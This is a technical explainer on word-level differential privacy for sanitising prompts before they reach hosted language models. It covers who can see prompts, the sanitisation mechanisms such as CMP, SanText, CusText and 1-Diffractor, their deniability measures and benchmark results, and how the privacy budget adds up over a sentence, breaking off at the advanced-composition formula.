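# Word-level differential privacy for prompts: how the guarantee adds up over a sentence, and whether it protects users of hosted language models

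## Prompts, hosted models and what differential privacy promises

Word-level differential privacy randomly alters the words of a prompt before the user sends it to a hosted language model, which is one that runs on a company's servers. A program on the user's device replaces each word with a randomly drawn one, often a word of similar use and sometimes the same word. "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" might leave the device as "Can I take aspirin with my heart pressure pills?" The hosted model receives and answers only the altered sentence. A number called the privacy budget, written ε, sets how strongly the text is altered, and the method comes with a mathematical guarantee.

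The method appears mostly in research papers. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) looked at 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts and found that none used differential privacy. The tools ran a model on the user's own machine, masked sensitive words, or relied on secured hardware.

### Who can see a prompt

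The provider receives the whole prompt because its model needs it to answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that a limited number of authorised employees can access content, and that it may send selected portions to outside firms for annotation and safety work. It also uses ChatGPT conversations to train later models unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

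Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told him that it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed that it also uses human review.

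Advertising and analytics companies may also receive what a user types. Chatbot websites carry much the same advertising and analytics scripts as online shops, and a script on a page can read what the page displays. In September 2026, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, examined the websites of nine prominent chatbot services and the Android apps of the eight that had one. All nine services included at least one third-party advertising or tracking tool. Six of the websites and three of the apps sent conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties, often with an identifier that persists between visits.

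*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026 to see how often users' text gets out. The team entered the same prompts on each general-purpose site and subject-specific prompts on health, law and education sites, then searched the outgoing traffic for them. Nine platforms, not including ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, sent the user's exact words to a tracker. Twenty-one sent the conversation's title, which can be revealing because the platform generates it as a summary of what the user asked. On eight of the 13 general-purpose platforms that leaked a title or prompt, a single company received both the conversation and the user's email address. ChatGPT and Grok had removed their trackers by the time the team ran its follow-up tests. An earlier audit of 20 chatbots, *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), found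 that private-chat modes cut third-party tracking substantially.

Courts can also demand prompts. In January 2026 a federal court affirmed orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs in a copyright case. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied the magistrate judge: a sample far smaller than the full tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order on how the parties may use the material. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the same judge ordered the production of 88 million output logs in March. Cases about individuals are rarer or harder to count. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs.

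If a sanitiser on the user's device runs before the text enters the web page, the trackers, the contractors, the court and whatever part of the service writes the title all receive the sanitised version. It doesn't hide the email address on the account. It also doesn't help much when the police search the user's own phone, as they did in one of the cases that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe, if the phone still holds the original wording.

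### The adversary and the two harms

Any claim that a prompt is "protected" needs a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker can see. Ganesh and colleagues trust only the local environment, which is the user's device or, for an employee, perhaps the employer's own systems. They treat everything outside it as potentially hostile, including the connection and the hosted model.

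For word-level sanitisation, the natural choice of adversary is a provider that lacks only the original text and the random draws that altered it. The provider sees every word of the sanitised prompt, knows which sanitiser the user ran and at what ε, and, as the operator of a large language model, can draw on extensive general knowledge of language and the world. Assuming that the sanitiser is public is reasonable because researchers publish these programs, and differential privacy does not depend on keeping the procedure secret.

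This is a pessimistic picture of most providers, since no evidence above suggests that OpenAI or anyone else tries to unscramble prompts. But a guarantee that holds against the provider, whatever it already knows, also holds against anyone who later gets the text from the provider, such as a contractor, advertising company, litigant or thief. That makes such a guarantee a sensible standard even for a user who trusts the company.

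Such an adversary could harm the writer in two ways. It could recover the sensitive content, for instance by working out that the altered question above was about ibuprofen and blood pressure. It could also identify the writer, when no name is attached, from style, favourite topics or small personal details.

Whether a prompt's content or its writer's identity needs protecting depends on who holds the text. A provider whose customer is logged in under a real email address already knows who wrote the prompt, so only the content is left to protect. The lawyer with 20 million de-identified logs can read the content but doesn't have the writers' names. Replacing words could protect against one of these readers and fail against the other. A prompt about a common illness may still be readable after sanitisation without revealing who wrote it, while a prompt that has lost its key word may keep phrasing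 that identifies its writer.

### How differential privacy limits what an observer learns

Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006, with databases in mind. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of its patients who have diabetes. If it publishes the exact count, someone who already knows about every patient but one can work out the last by subtraction. So the hospital adds a little random noise to the count. The procedure M that produces the noisy answer is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set T of possible answers,

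Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T]

where e is about 2.718. Changing one record, in other words, can make any published result at most e^ε times likelier. At ε = 0 the two databases give every result with the same probability, and the answer carries no information at all about the record. Larger values of ε allow more.

The hospital in this example holds the true records, and patients have to trust it with them. Somebody who distrusts the recipient needs the local version, in which each person adds the noise before handing anything over. Local differential privacy requires that for any two possible inputs x and x′, and any output y,

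Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y].

This is much more demanding, because the two inputs can be any two prompts the user might have sent, however different, rather than two datasets that share thousands of other people's records.

The simplest local method is randomised response, which survey researchers devised in the 1960s for embarrassing questions. A respondent who is asked "Have you ever taken antidepressants?" gives the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, the respondent tells the truth 73.1% of the time and lies 26.9% of the time. A "yes" is then 2.718 times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, which is the largest ratio that differential privacy permits at ε = 1.

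What does an observer learn from hearing "yes"? By Bayes' rule, the odds after hearing it are the odds before, multiplied by that ratio. An observer who began at evens therefore ends at odds of 2.718 to 1, or a belief of 73%, and no amount of cleverness will take it higher. The same arithmetic for other budgets shows how fast the protection thins out:

| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 10% |
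|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

At ε = 10 the respondent almost always gives the true answer. An observer's final certainty also depends on their starting belief. One who was already 90% sure can reach 96% at ε = 1, but most of that certainty was there before the answer. Ganesh and colleagues note more generally that differential privacy bounds leakage in relative terms rather than preventing it entirely. It limits how far the output can change a belief but has no effect on what the observer already knew.

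Randomised response works well for surveys because the lies cancel out over a crowd. If 300 of 1,000 people have taken antidepressants, about 408 will report that they have at ε = 1. A statistician who knows the lying rate can work back to roughly 300, give or take a few dozen, even though no individual answer can be trusted. A hosted model has to answer a single noisy text from one person, so it cannot average the noise away.

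### Hiding a word among its neighbours

Local differential privacy is harder to use with words than with yes/no answers. In a vocabulary of 20,000 words, it requires that every word be able to turn into every other, and that the probability of producing any given word differ by no more than a factor of e^ε between any two input words. At ε = 1, the direct extension of randomised response would keep the true word about once in 7,400 tries and otherwise send another word chosen uniformly at random from the vocabulary.

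Much of that noise provides no protection a user would want. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (Hu, Habernal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a message about arriving at 2:00 pm. The writer may want it to be hard to distinguish from a message about 4:00 pm, but the standard definition also requires it to be hard to distinguish from one about "100:00 pm", a time that doesn't exist.

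Metric differential privacy relaxes the rule by letting the cap depend on how far apart two inputs are. With d(x, x′) for the distance between them, it requires

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = y].

Hu and colleagues' version adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side, which the pure form sets to zero. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proposed the idea in 2013 for location data, where a phone might hide its owner's street but not the city. Feyisetan and colleagues applied it to words in 2020.

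Words, unlike cities, have no obvious distance between them, so the method uses the distance between their embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Software learns these vectors from large collections of text so that words people use in similar ways lie close together. Words that are close together can still differ in meaning. For example, "hot" and "cold" tend to lie near each other because they appear in the same kinds of sentence.

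Suppose that "ibuprofen" lies 1 unit from "aspirin" and 6 units from "tractor" (the distances are invented). At ε = 1, a given output can be at most 2.7 times likelier under "ibuprofen" than under "aspirin", but up to about 403 times likelier than under "tractor". An observer who first thought the two drugs equally likely can become at most 73% sure which one the user wrote. If the choice were between "ibuprofen" and "tractor", the observer could become 99.8% sure. The sanitiser hides which painkiller the user takes but more or less reveals that it is a painkiller.

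Whether that is enough depends on the secret. Ganesh and colleagues warn about almost this case, because replacing the real drug with a similar one can still reveal a good deal about the patient's condition. The relaxation also changes what ε means. Doubling every distance in the embedding weakens the guarantee at the same ε, so an ε of 5 under metric differential privacy is not comparable with an ε of 5 under local differential privacy, or even under metric differential privacy with a different embedding.

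### What the recipient can do with the output

Once the noisy words have left the device, nothing anyone computes from them can weaken the formal guarantee. This is the post-processing rule, and it holds for all the versions of differential privacy above. Suppose the provider uses its best model to guess the original prompt. The probability of any particular guess is a sum over the sanitised texts that could lead to it, with each text's probability multiplied by the chance that the model then makes that guess. The cap applies to the probability of each text, so it also applies to the sum. A better model can make better use of the evidence in the noisy words, but it can't get more evidence from them than the cap allows.

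The rule also helps the user. A program on the device can correct the grammar of the sanitised prompt without weakening the privacy guarantee, provided it uses only the sanitised words. If it also uses the original prompt to choose corrections, it releases new information from that prompt, and the guarantee no longer covers the result.

The provider may still guess the original words well. If a model receives "blood" and "tablets" in a medical question, it may fill in "pressure" from its knowledge of English. This breaks no bound, because the model had that knowledge before the prompt arrived. The words of a sentence are evidence about one another, and the bound for a single word does not count what the other noisy words reveal about it.

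Each replaced word in a prompt is a separate noisy release about the same text, and each release adds to the privacy loss. The rules for calculating the total loss over many releases are called composition rules. Under the simplest one, the total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for each word.

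## The case for replacing words one at a time

The total privacy loss grows with every word, which is a serious drawback. Researchers accept it because replacing words one at a time is easy to deploy and nobody has to decide beforehand which words are secret.

### What the designers set out to build

*Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes a setup much like a protected prompt, in which users who trust nobody else sanitise their text on their own devices. The paper suggests sanitising queries as well as training data, for example before a user sends a medical history to a diagnosis service. The result is ordinary text, so the provider can feed it to an existing model with little or no change, and the user can read it before sending it. Some rival methods instead send a noisy vector of several hundred numbers, and few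 users could tell from these whether their diagnosis was still recoverable.

The obvious alternative to replacing words one at a time is a filter that finds and removes sensitive details. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, reject such filters because nobody can foresee what an attacker will already know. A filter might remove a patient's name but leave in a village and a rare disease that together identify the patient. A sanitiser that treats every word alike doesn't need to know which details are sensitive. It also has a proven privacy guarantee for each word, and a parameter, ε, that sets the trade-off between protecting privacy and preserving meaning.

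Feyisetan and colleagues, who all worked at Amazon, considered a different setting, in which a trusted company collects one word from each user, such as a survey answer, and wants to share the words with its analysts without exposing the users. They did not try to extend the theory to everything one user contributes. They claim differential privacy only in the metric sense, not the classical one.

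### Adding noise to a word's vector

The Amazon mechanism, which later papers call CMP, MADLIB or FBDD, looks up a word's embedding, adds a random vector to it, and outputs the vocabulary word nearest to the result. Sometimes the nearest word is the original, so the word stays unchanged.

The random vector z has a probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is its length. All directions are equally likely, and the density falls as z gets longer. A larger ε makes it fall faster, which keeps the noisy point closer to the original. To draw z, the program picks a random direction and then a length from a gamma distribution with mean n/ε, where n is the number of dimensions in the embedding. At ε = 10, the average length is 5 in a 50-dimensional embedding and 30 in a 300-dimensional one. This is partly why these papers test budgets of 20 or 50, which would look unusually large under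 ordinary differential privacy.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The distances from any point to two words w and w′ differ by at most d(w, w′), the distance between the words. The probability density of the noisy vector at that point is therefore at most e^(ε × d(w, w′)) times higher if the user wrote w than if the user wrote w′. This holds at every point, so the same bound applies to the probability that the vector lands in the region nearest to any given output word. Choosing the nearest word is post-processing, so it does not weaken the guarantee.

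Feyisetan and colleagues give examples of their method's output for the word "hockey". At a setting where the average word stayed unchanged in about 50 of 1,000 runs, the outputs included "futsal", "broomball" and "baseballer". At a setting where the average word stayed unchanged in about 300 runs, they included "nhl" and "hockey" itself. The general subject is clear in both cases, as the designers intended, because they assume that an analyst needs only the gist of a word.

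They also tested the mechanism on search queries, using an auditing program that tries to identify which queries were in a model's training data. The auditor scored perfectly against two older ways of scrambling queries. Under CMP with a 300-dimensional embedding, it identified none of the training queries at budgets up to 23. Its AUC, a measure on which 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guesswork, was 0.36 at a budget of 23 and 0.98 at 52. The lowest budgets gave odd results, though. At ε = 12 the AUC was 0.04, so reversing the auditor's ranking would make it nearly perfect. The budget clearly affects the auditor's performance, but this experiment is weak evidence about which settings are safe.

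CMP also protects some words much less than others. A word with no close neighbours in the embedding space may still be the nearest word to its own noisy point after a large displacement, in which case CMP leaves it unchanged. In *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric*, Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) measured these distances for a vocabulary drawn from tweets. The most isolated word was 35 times as far from its nearest neighbour as the least isolated word was from its own. The 50 most isolated words were rare, each appearing in about 0.1% of tweets on average. Rare words often point to a particular person, so CMP tends to leave unchanged the words that most need protection.

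Turning up the noise would move those words, but it would also wreck all the others. Xu and colleagues instead change the shape of the noise. They replace the ordinary length ‖z‖ with

‖z‖_RM = √( zᵀ [λΣ + (1 − λ)I]⁻¹ z )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's vectors, rescaled so that the average variance is 1, and I is the identity matrix. The cloud of possible noise, which was a sphere, becomes an ellipsoid that stretches along the directions in which words differ most. The number λ sets how far it stretches: λ = 0 gives CMP back, and λ = 1 gives the full effect. An isolated word then has a better chance of landing near some other word. The guarantee now uses the new distance as well, so the cap is tighter for two words that differ along a stretched direction and looser for two that differ along a squeezed one. The stretch is the same for the whole vocabulary, and the team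 left the idea of fitting it to each word's own surroundings to later work.

### Drawing the replacement directly

Yue and colleagues' sanitiser, SanText, does without noisy vectors. It uses the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007 for choosing an item from a list at random while favouring the suitable ones. For an input word x, SanText outputs the word y with probability

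Pr[M(x) = y] = C_x × e^(−½ × ε × d(x, y))

where C_x is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The closer y is to x, the likelier it is, and x itself, at distance zero, is always the likeliest.

Suppose the vocabulary has four words: "ibuprofen", "aspirin", "insulin" and "tractor". "Ibuprofen" is 1 unit from "aspirin", 3 from "insulin" and 6 from "tractor" (again, the distances are invented). At ε = 1 the four words get weights of 1, e^(−0.5) = 0.607, e^(−1.5) = 0.223 and e^(−3) = 0.050. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.879, gives the probabilities. At ε = 4 the exponents are four times as large.

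| Word sent when the user writes "ibuprofen" | Distance | Probability at ε = 1 | Probability at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ibuprofen | 0 | 53.2% | 87.9% |
| aspirin | 1 | 32.3% | 11.9% |
| insulin | 3 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| tractor | 6 | 2.6% | 0.0005% |

Suppose the provider receives "aspirin" and wants to know whether the user wrote "aspirin" or "ibuprofen". If "aspirin" is also 3 units from "insulin" and 6 from "tractor", it stays unchanged with the same 53.2% probability at ε = 1. The output is then 1.65 times as likely if the user wrote "aspirin" as if the user wrote "ibuprofen", which is within the cap of 2.72. A provider that initially considered the two words equally likely would now be 62% sure that the user wrote "aspirin". At ε = 4, the ratio is 7.4, the cap is 54.6, and the provider would be 88% sure.

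The ratio stays below the cap here because the ½ in the formula allows for two changes, and only one occurs. Changing the input word can alter both the output's weight and C_x, each by a factor of up to e^(½εd), for a combined factor of up to e^(εd). In this example C_x is the same for the two drugs, so the ratio is at most e^(½εd).

Like CMP, SanText protects isolated words less well. If "tractor" lies 6 units from all three drugs, it stays unchanged 87.0% of the time at ε = 1, compared with 53.2% for "ibuprofen".

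A realistic vocabulary contains thousands of unrelated words and only a handful of good substitutes. If we add 10,000 words that are each as far from "ibuprofen" as "tractor" is, each has a tiny weight, but their combined weight is so large that at ε = 1 the chance of getting any of the three drugs falls to 0.4%. That chance is 50% at ε = 3 and 95% at ε = 4, where the sanitiser leaves "ibuprofen" unchanged 83% of the time. The useful range of ε is therefore narrow, since the output is mostly unrelated words below it and usually the original word above it.

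Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern. They used SanText to alter a collection of film reviews with a vocabulary of 14,730 words, then trained a program to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The program was right 51% of the time at ε = 1, which is about as good as guessing, 58% at ε = 2 and 84% at ε = 3, compared with 93% on unaltered text. SanText was also faster than CMP, taking about 2 minutes for the whole collection instead of about 117, because it can calculate all its probabilities once and store them.

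### Small sets and long lists

One way to deal with the many unrelated words is to exclude them as possible replacements. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy*, do this with CusText, which divides the vocabulary into small sets before it sanitises any text. The program picks a word that is not yet in a set and groups it with its nearest neighbours among the remaining words to form a set of K words, where K is 20 in most of the team's tests. It repeats this until no words remain. CusText can replace a word with any other word in its set, but not with a word from outside it.

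Within a set, CusText also uses the exponential mechanism. It rescales the distances to run from 0 to 1, then gives each output a weight of e^(−½ε × rescaled distance). In a set of 20 words at ε = 1, the farthest word has 61% of the original's weight, so the draw is nearly even. CusText keeps the original word between 5% and 8% of the time, depending on how far the other words are from it.

The guarantee is ordinary ε-differential privacy with no distance in the exponent, but it holds only between words that share a set. A provider that receives "aspirin" can't tell with much confidence which of the set's 20 words the user wrote, but it can rule out the rest of the 65,713-word vocabulary. Under SanText, any output leaves at least a tiny chance that the user wrote an unrelated word such as "tractor".

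CusText's advantage over SanText in Chen and colleagues' headline comparison comes partly from its weaker guarantee. They trained classifiers on film reviews that each method had altered at budgets of 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was 70% to 72% with CusText and about 50% with SanText, which is no better than guessing. To put the two on the same scale, the team multiplied SanText's ε by the largest distance between any two words, so that its budget capped the ratio of output probabilities for every pair in the vocabulary. CusText's budget capped it only for pairs within a set of 20 words. The comparison does show that SanText leaves classifiers little to learn from when its guarantee has to hold between all words at an ordinary budget of 3.

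The grouping also causes problems. When a word comes up late, its best neighbours are already in other groups. Chen and colleagues report that "she" and "alice" were grouped with poor matches and were easier to identify than "car" or "happy". In their tests, words outside the vocabulary, apart from numbers, also stayed unchanged. In a real prompt, those could include an unusual surname or the name of a new drug.

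Unlike the metric methods, CusText can use any measure of similarity, because its proof doesn't need the triangle inequality. The team got better results with Counter-Fitting, an embedding that represents synonyms better, than with GloVe, a general-purpose embedding that most of these papers use.

*1-Diffractor* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2024) simplifies the geometry further by flattening the embedding into a list. It starts with a random word and repeatedly adds the unused word nearest to the last one, until the list contains the whole vocabulary. To replace a word, it moves a random number of places up or down the list and outputs the word there. The chance of moving k places is proportional to e^(−ε|k|). A word stays the same with probability (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 5% at ε = 0.1, 46% at ε = 1 and 91% at ε = 3. At ε = 1, about 97% of outputs are within three places of the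 original.

The distance in the guarantee is now the number of places between two words on the list. At ε = 1, the probability ratio is at most 2.7 for neighbours, which hides them well from each other, but the cap is already about 22,000 for words ten places apart. A word can have only two immediate neighbours on a list but may have a dozen close neighbours in the embedding, so good synonyms can end up thousands of places apart. To address this, the team builds several lists from different embeddings, runs the word through all of them and picks one result at random. This makes the output more varied but weakens the formal cap, which has to use the largest separation between the two words on any of the lists.

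1-Diffractor's main advantage is speed, which matters for a program that has to run on the user's own device. Its developers measured it at more than 15 times the speed of earlier methods. Each list takes about 20 seconds to build on an ordinary processor, and a set of five needs about 150 megabytes of memory. Classifiers also did well on its output, reaching 85% accuracy on film reviews with the best version at ε = 1, compared with 53% for CMP and 90% for unaltered text. Some of that lead over CMP comes from 1-Diffractor leaving nearly half the words unchanged at this setting.

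### Leaving harmless words alone

Changing "the" or "with" protects nobody and makes a sentence hard to read. SanText and CusText therefore have "+" versions that treat such words differently.

SanText+ ranks the vocabulary by frequency and treats the rarest words, 90% of the vocabulary in the main tests, as sensitive. These go through SanText as before, but can only turn into other sensitive words. A common word turns into a sensitive one with probability p and otherwise stays the same. The team set p = 0.3, so 70% of common words stay the same. Replacing the rest helps hide the sensitive words, since a rare word in the output could originally have been "the". But it also adds ln(1/p), or 1.2 at this setting, to the cap for sensitive outputs.

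CusText+ is simpler. It keeps any word that appears on a standard list of stopwords (function words such as "and" or "is") and replaces the rest.

At ε = 1, sparing common words raised the accuracy of film-review classifiers from 51% with SanText to 78% with SanText+ in Yue and colleagues' tests, and from 70% with CusText to 75% with CusText+ in Chen and colleagues'. But a common word that appears in SanText+'s output must be the word the user wrote, because no other word can produce it. Such words have no protection, which matters when adding up the guarantee over a sentence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stopwords may also help an attacker infer the words around them.

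The "+" versions also lose part of the original argument, because someone again has to decide what is sensitive. Yue and colleagues point out that "breast cancer" would count as a common, harmless term in a collection of texts by breast-cancer patients. That is reasonable when everyone in the collection is known to have the disease. But a user who sends one prompt to a general-purpose model isn't part of such a group, and a frequency list from the wrong collection would let the diagnosis through.

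### How the designers measure deniability

Because values of ε aren't comparable across embeddings, Feyisetan and colleagues proposed running the sanitiser many times on each word and recording how often the word comes out unchanged (N_w) and how many different words it yields (S_w). Strictly, S_w is the size of the smallest set of outputs that covers nearly all of the probability, but in practice researchers count the distinct outputs. A user can plausibly deny having written a word if N_w is low and S_w is high.

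Xu and colleagues used both measures to compare CMP with their stretched noise on 300-dimensional FastText word embeddings. They repeated the test 100 times for each word.

| ε | Times unchanged, CMP | Times unchanged, Mahalanobis | Different outputs, CMP | Different outputs, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 9.0 | 70.3 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 68.9 | 29.7 | 25.8 | 63.3 |
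| 20 | 95.3 | 66.2 | 4.5 | 24.6 |
| 40 | 99.9 | 92.8 | 1.1 | 5.3 |

The stretch makes the most difference at middle values of ε. At ε = 10 it cuts the number of unchanged words by more than half, and the team found no significant loss of accuracy in classifiers trained on tweets and text messages.

These are averages over the vocabulary, and individual words vary widely. At ε = 10 under CMP, the survival rate had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across words. Feyisetan and colleagues recommend choosing ε based on the worst-protected word rather than the average. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors at ε = 5, they found that no word survived more than 500 times in 1,000 runs and every word yielded at least 300 different outputs.

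Yue and colleagues add a measure of how many different input words could have led to a given output. This is closer to what deniability means, because the provider sees the output and has to guess the input. A cipher that replaced every word with its own fixed partner, such as "ibuprofen" with "umbrella", would have a perfect survival score of zero, but anyone with the key could read the text. High variety doesn't guarantee safety either, since the outputs could all be names of similar drugs. All three measures also assess words one at a time, although the provider sees a whole sentence.

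### Seven mechanisms side by side

The papers above used different data, vocabularies and budgets, so their figures are hard to compare. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2024) compares seven mechanisms on the same two tasks, judging whether a film review is favourable and sorting news items by topic. It uses three sizes of GloVe embedding and budgets of 1, 5 and 10. CusText and 1-Diffractor were not among the seven.

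Besides CMP, Mahalanobis and SanText, the benchmark included four other methods. SynTF, a forerunner from 2018, draws synonyms from a dictionary database. Vickrey adds noise as CMP does but picks at random between the two words nearest to the noisy point, excluding the original word. Gumbel chooses among a small, randomly sized set of the word's nearest neighbours. TEM applies the exponential mechanism to words within a fixed distance of the original and treats all others as a single option.

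The table gives results for film reviews at ε = 10 with 300-dimensional vectors. The classifier scored 84.5% on unaltered text. The last column shows each mechanism's output for one review, which began "sorry gave rating give movie walk fall asleep" after the team had removed minor words.

| Mechanism | Times unchanged in 100 | Different outputs in 100 | Accuracy | Start of the altered review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
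| SynTF | 32.6 | 5.1 | 76.2% | bad cave_in blackleg ease_up movie paseo hang at_peace |
| CMP | 27.8 | 71.5 | 75.0% | cardiff interpretation efficiency hollywood movie stooped reacting sleep |
| Mahalanobis | 20.4 | 78.9 | 67.9% | sad summary rating age movie mum monarch asleep |
| SanText | 14.3 | 85.5 | 69.4% | sorry gave rating give movie begun fall asleep |
| Gumbel | 27.7 | 13.6 | 81.2% | ashamed giving rating given starred walked coming sleep |
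| Vickrey | 5.8 | 91.0 | 69.2% | miserable assertion plunging invocation jerker sabre competing appetizer |
| TEM | 99.9 | 0.1 | 83.2% | sorry gave rating give movie walk fall asleep |

TEM has the highest accuracy because it changes almost nothing at this budget. At ε = 1 it replaced nearly every word, and accuracy fell to 50%. Gumbel has the second-highest accuracy, and its altered review is the easiest to follow, but it draws on only about 14 alternatives for each word. Vickrey has the best deniability figures, but its output is nearly incoherent. No mechanism in the table produces varied output while staying close to the original text's accuracy.

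Some of the figures are uncertain. In the benchmark, SanText's survival rate on film reviews stays at about 14% as ε rises from 1 to 10, and its accuracy drops slightly. Meisenbacher and colleagues attribute this to SanText's design, but the benchmark's implementation or choice of words is a likelier explanation, because under SanText's formula a word's chance of surviving must rise with ε, and accuracy climbed steeply in Yue and colleagues' tests. The deniability figures come from only 25 words per dataset. For CMP, 28% of words survived at ε = 10 in the benchmark, whereas Xu and colleagues found 65% with GloVe vectors of the same size. A user who took ε = 10 from one paper could get quite different protection from what the other reports.

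The method performs best on the news task. At ε = 10 with 300-dimensional vectors, CMP changed 69% of the words, but accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 82.5%. A report on a football match is still recognizable as sport after most of its words have changed. Replacing words one at a time can therefore work well for anyone who needs only the general topic, although the provider learns that topic too.

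However, classification is an easier task than answering prompts. The classifier only picks one of two or four labels, and the team trained it on text passed through the same sanitiser, so it could learn to handle the noise. Someone who sends a single prompt to a hosted model can't retrain the model first, and usually wants an answer that depends on the details.

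## How the privacy budget adds up over a sentence

Each budget in those tests, such as ε = 10, applied to a single word. The provider receives the whole prompt, so the user needs to know how much the entire altered sentence can reveal. The calculation is short when the sanitiser draws each replacement independently.

### From one word to a sentence

Suppose the user writes the words x₁ to xₙ and the provider receives y₁ to yₙ. Each word gets its own random draw, so the probability of the whole output is a product:

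Pr[M(x) = y] = Pr[M(x₁) = y₁] × … × Pr[M(xₙ) = yₙ]

Now take any other sentence x′ of the same length. Under local differential privacy, each factor in the product is at most e^ε times the matching factor for x′. Multiplying the n caps together gives

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(nε) × Pr[M(x′) = y].

This rule is basic composition. The document budget is n times the per-word budget or, if the words have different budgets, their sum.

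The rule overstates the risk when two sentences share most of their words. A word that is the same in both has the same probability of producing any given output, so it cancels out of the ratio between the two sentences' output probabilities. If the sentences differ in k positions, that ratio is at most e^(kε), however long they are. This is a case of group privacy, which *Element Level Differential Privacy* (Asi, Duchi and Javidbakht, 2019) states for datasets that differ in several entries.

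Suppose a user writes, "My midwife says the scan shows twins. Is nausea normal this trimester?" The provider considers whether the original was instead, "My dentist says the x-ray shows decay. Is soreness normal this month?" Both prompts have 12 words, and they differ in five. At ε = 1, the first bound allows a ratio of about 163,000, while the tighter one allows e^5, or about 148. Under the tighter bound, a provider that began at even odds could end at 148 to 1, or 99.3% confidence. The cap for a single word at the same ε was 73.1%.

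Suppose these are the only two possible prompts and the sanitiser uses randomised response at each of the five positions, sending the true word 73.1% of the time and its counterpart otherwise. All five true words get through 21% of the time, giving the provider odds of 148 to 1 for the right prompt. Exactly four get through 38% of the time, giving odds of 20 to 1. The provider is therefore at least 95% sure of the right prompt in 59% of cases. In 12% of cases, the evidence favours the wrong prompt.

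No proof can establish a cap lower than the sum for every sanitiser, because the ratio sometimes reaches the sum exactly. It does so for the five true words above, and in an example with noisy numbers in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022).

### Totals for real texts

In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) calculated document budgets for emails from the energy company Enron, Yelp reviews, and posts from a mental health forum. They took per-word budgets from the papers that introduced each sanitiser and multiplied them by the average length of a text. The table shows some of the totals, which they rounded down.

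| Collection | Average words | 1-Diffractor, ε = 0.1 | SanText+, ε = 1 | SanText+, ε = 3 | CMP, ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 77 | 7 | 77 | 231 | 1,541 |
| Yelp reviews | 209 | 20 | 208 | 625 | 4,172 |
| Mental health posts | 305 | 30 | 304 | 914 | 6,098 |

These sanitisers use metric differential privacy, so the exponent in the cap is the budget multiplied by a distance. If every word of one email is one unit from the matching word of another, a total budget of 77 allows a ratio of e^77, or about 3 × 10^33. Even the smallest total in the table, 7.7 before rounding, allows a ratio of about 2,200.

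The figure of 10^33 is an upper limit, and the true ratio may be far below it, so it does not show that the provider can read the email. But a limit this high rules out nothing that a user would worry about. Any protection at these settings has to come from how the sanitiser behaves in practice, which only experiments can measure.

The user could instead start with a total budget that gives a meaningful guarantee and divide it among the words. A document budget of 1 for a 200-word prompt leaves 0.005 for each word. With a 20,000-word vocabulary, randomised response at that setting would keep the true word about once in 19,900 tries, compared with once in 20,000 if it ignored the prompt, so the hosted model would receive 200 random words.

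### Sharper accounting

The simple sum describes the worst case, in which every word of the output points the provider in the same direction as strongly as the cap allows. Over 200 words at a small ε, that almost never happens. Steinke explains that the total can be smaller if the guarantee may ignore such rare outputs. The relaxed definition allows this by adding a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Roughly, δ is the chance that the evidence exceeds the cap, so δ = 10^-5 means one text in 100,000.

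Dwork and colleagues published the best-known rule of this kind, advanced composition, in 2010. For n words with a budget of ε each, it gives a total of

n × ε × (e^ε − 1) + ε × √(2n × ln(1/δ)).

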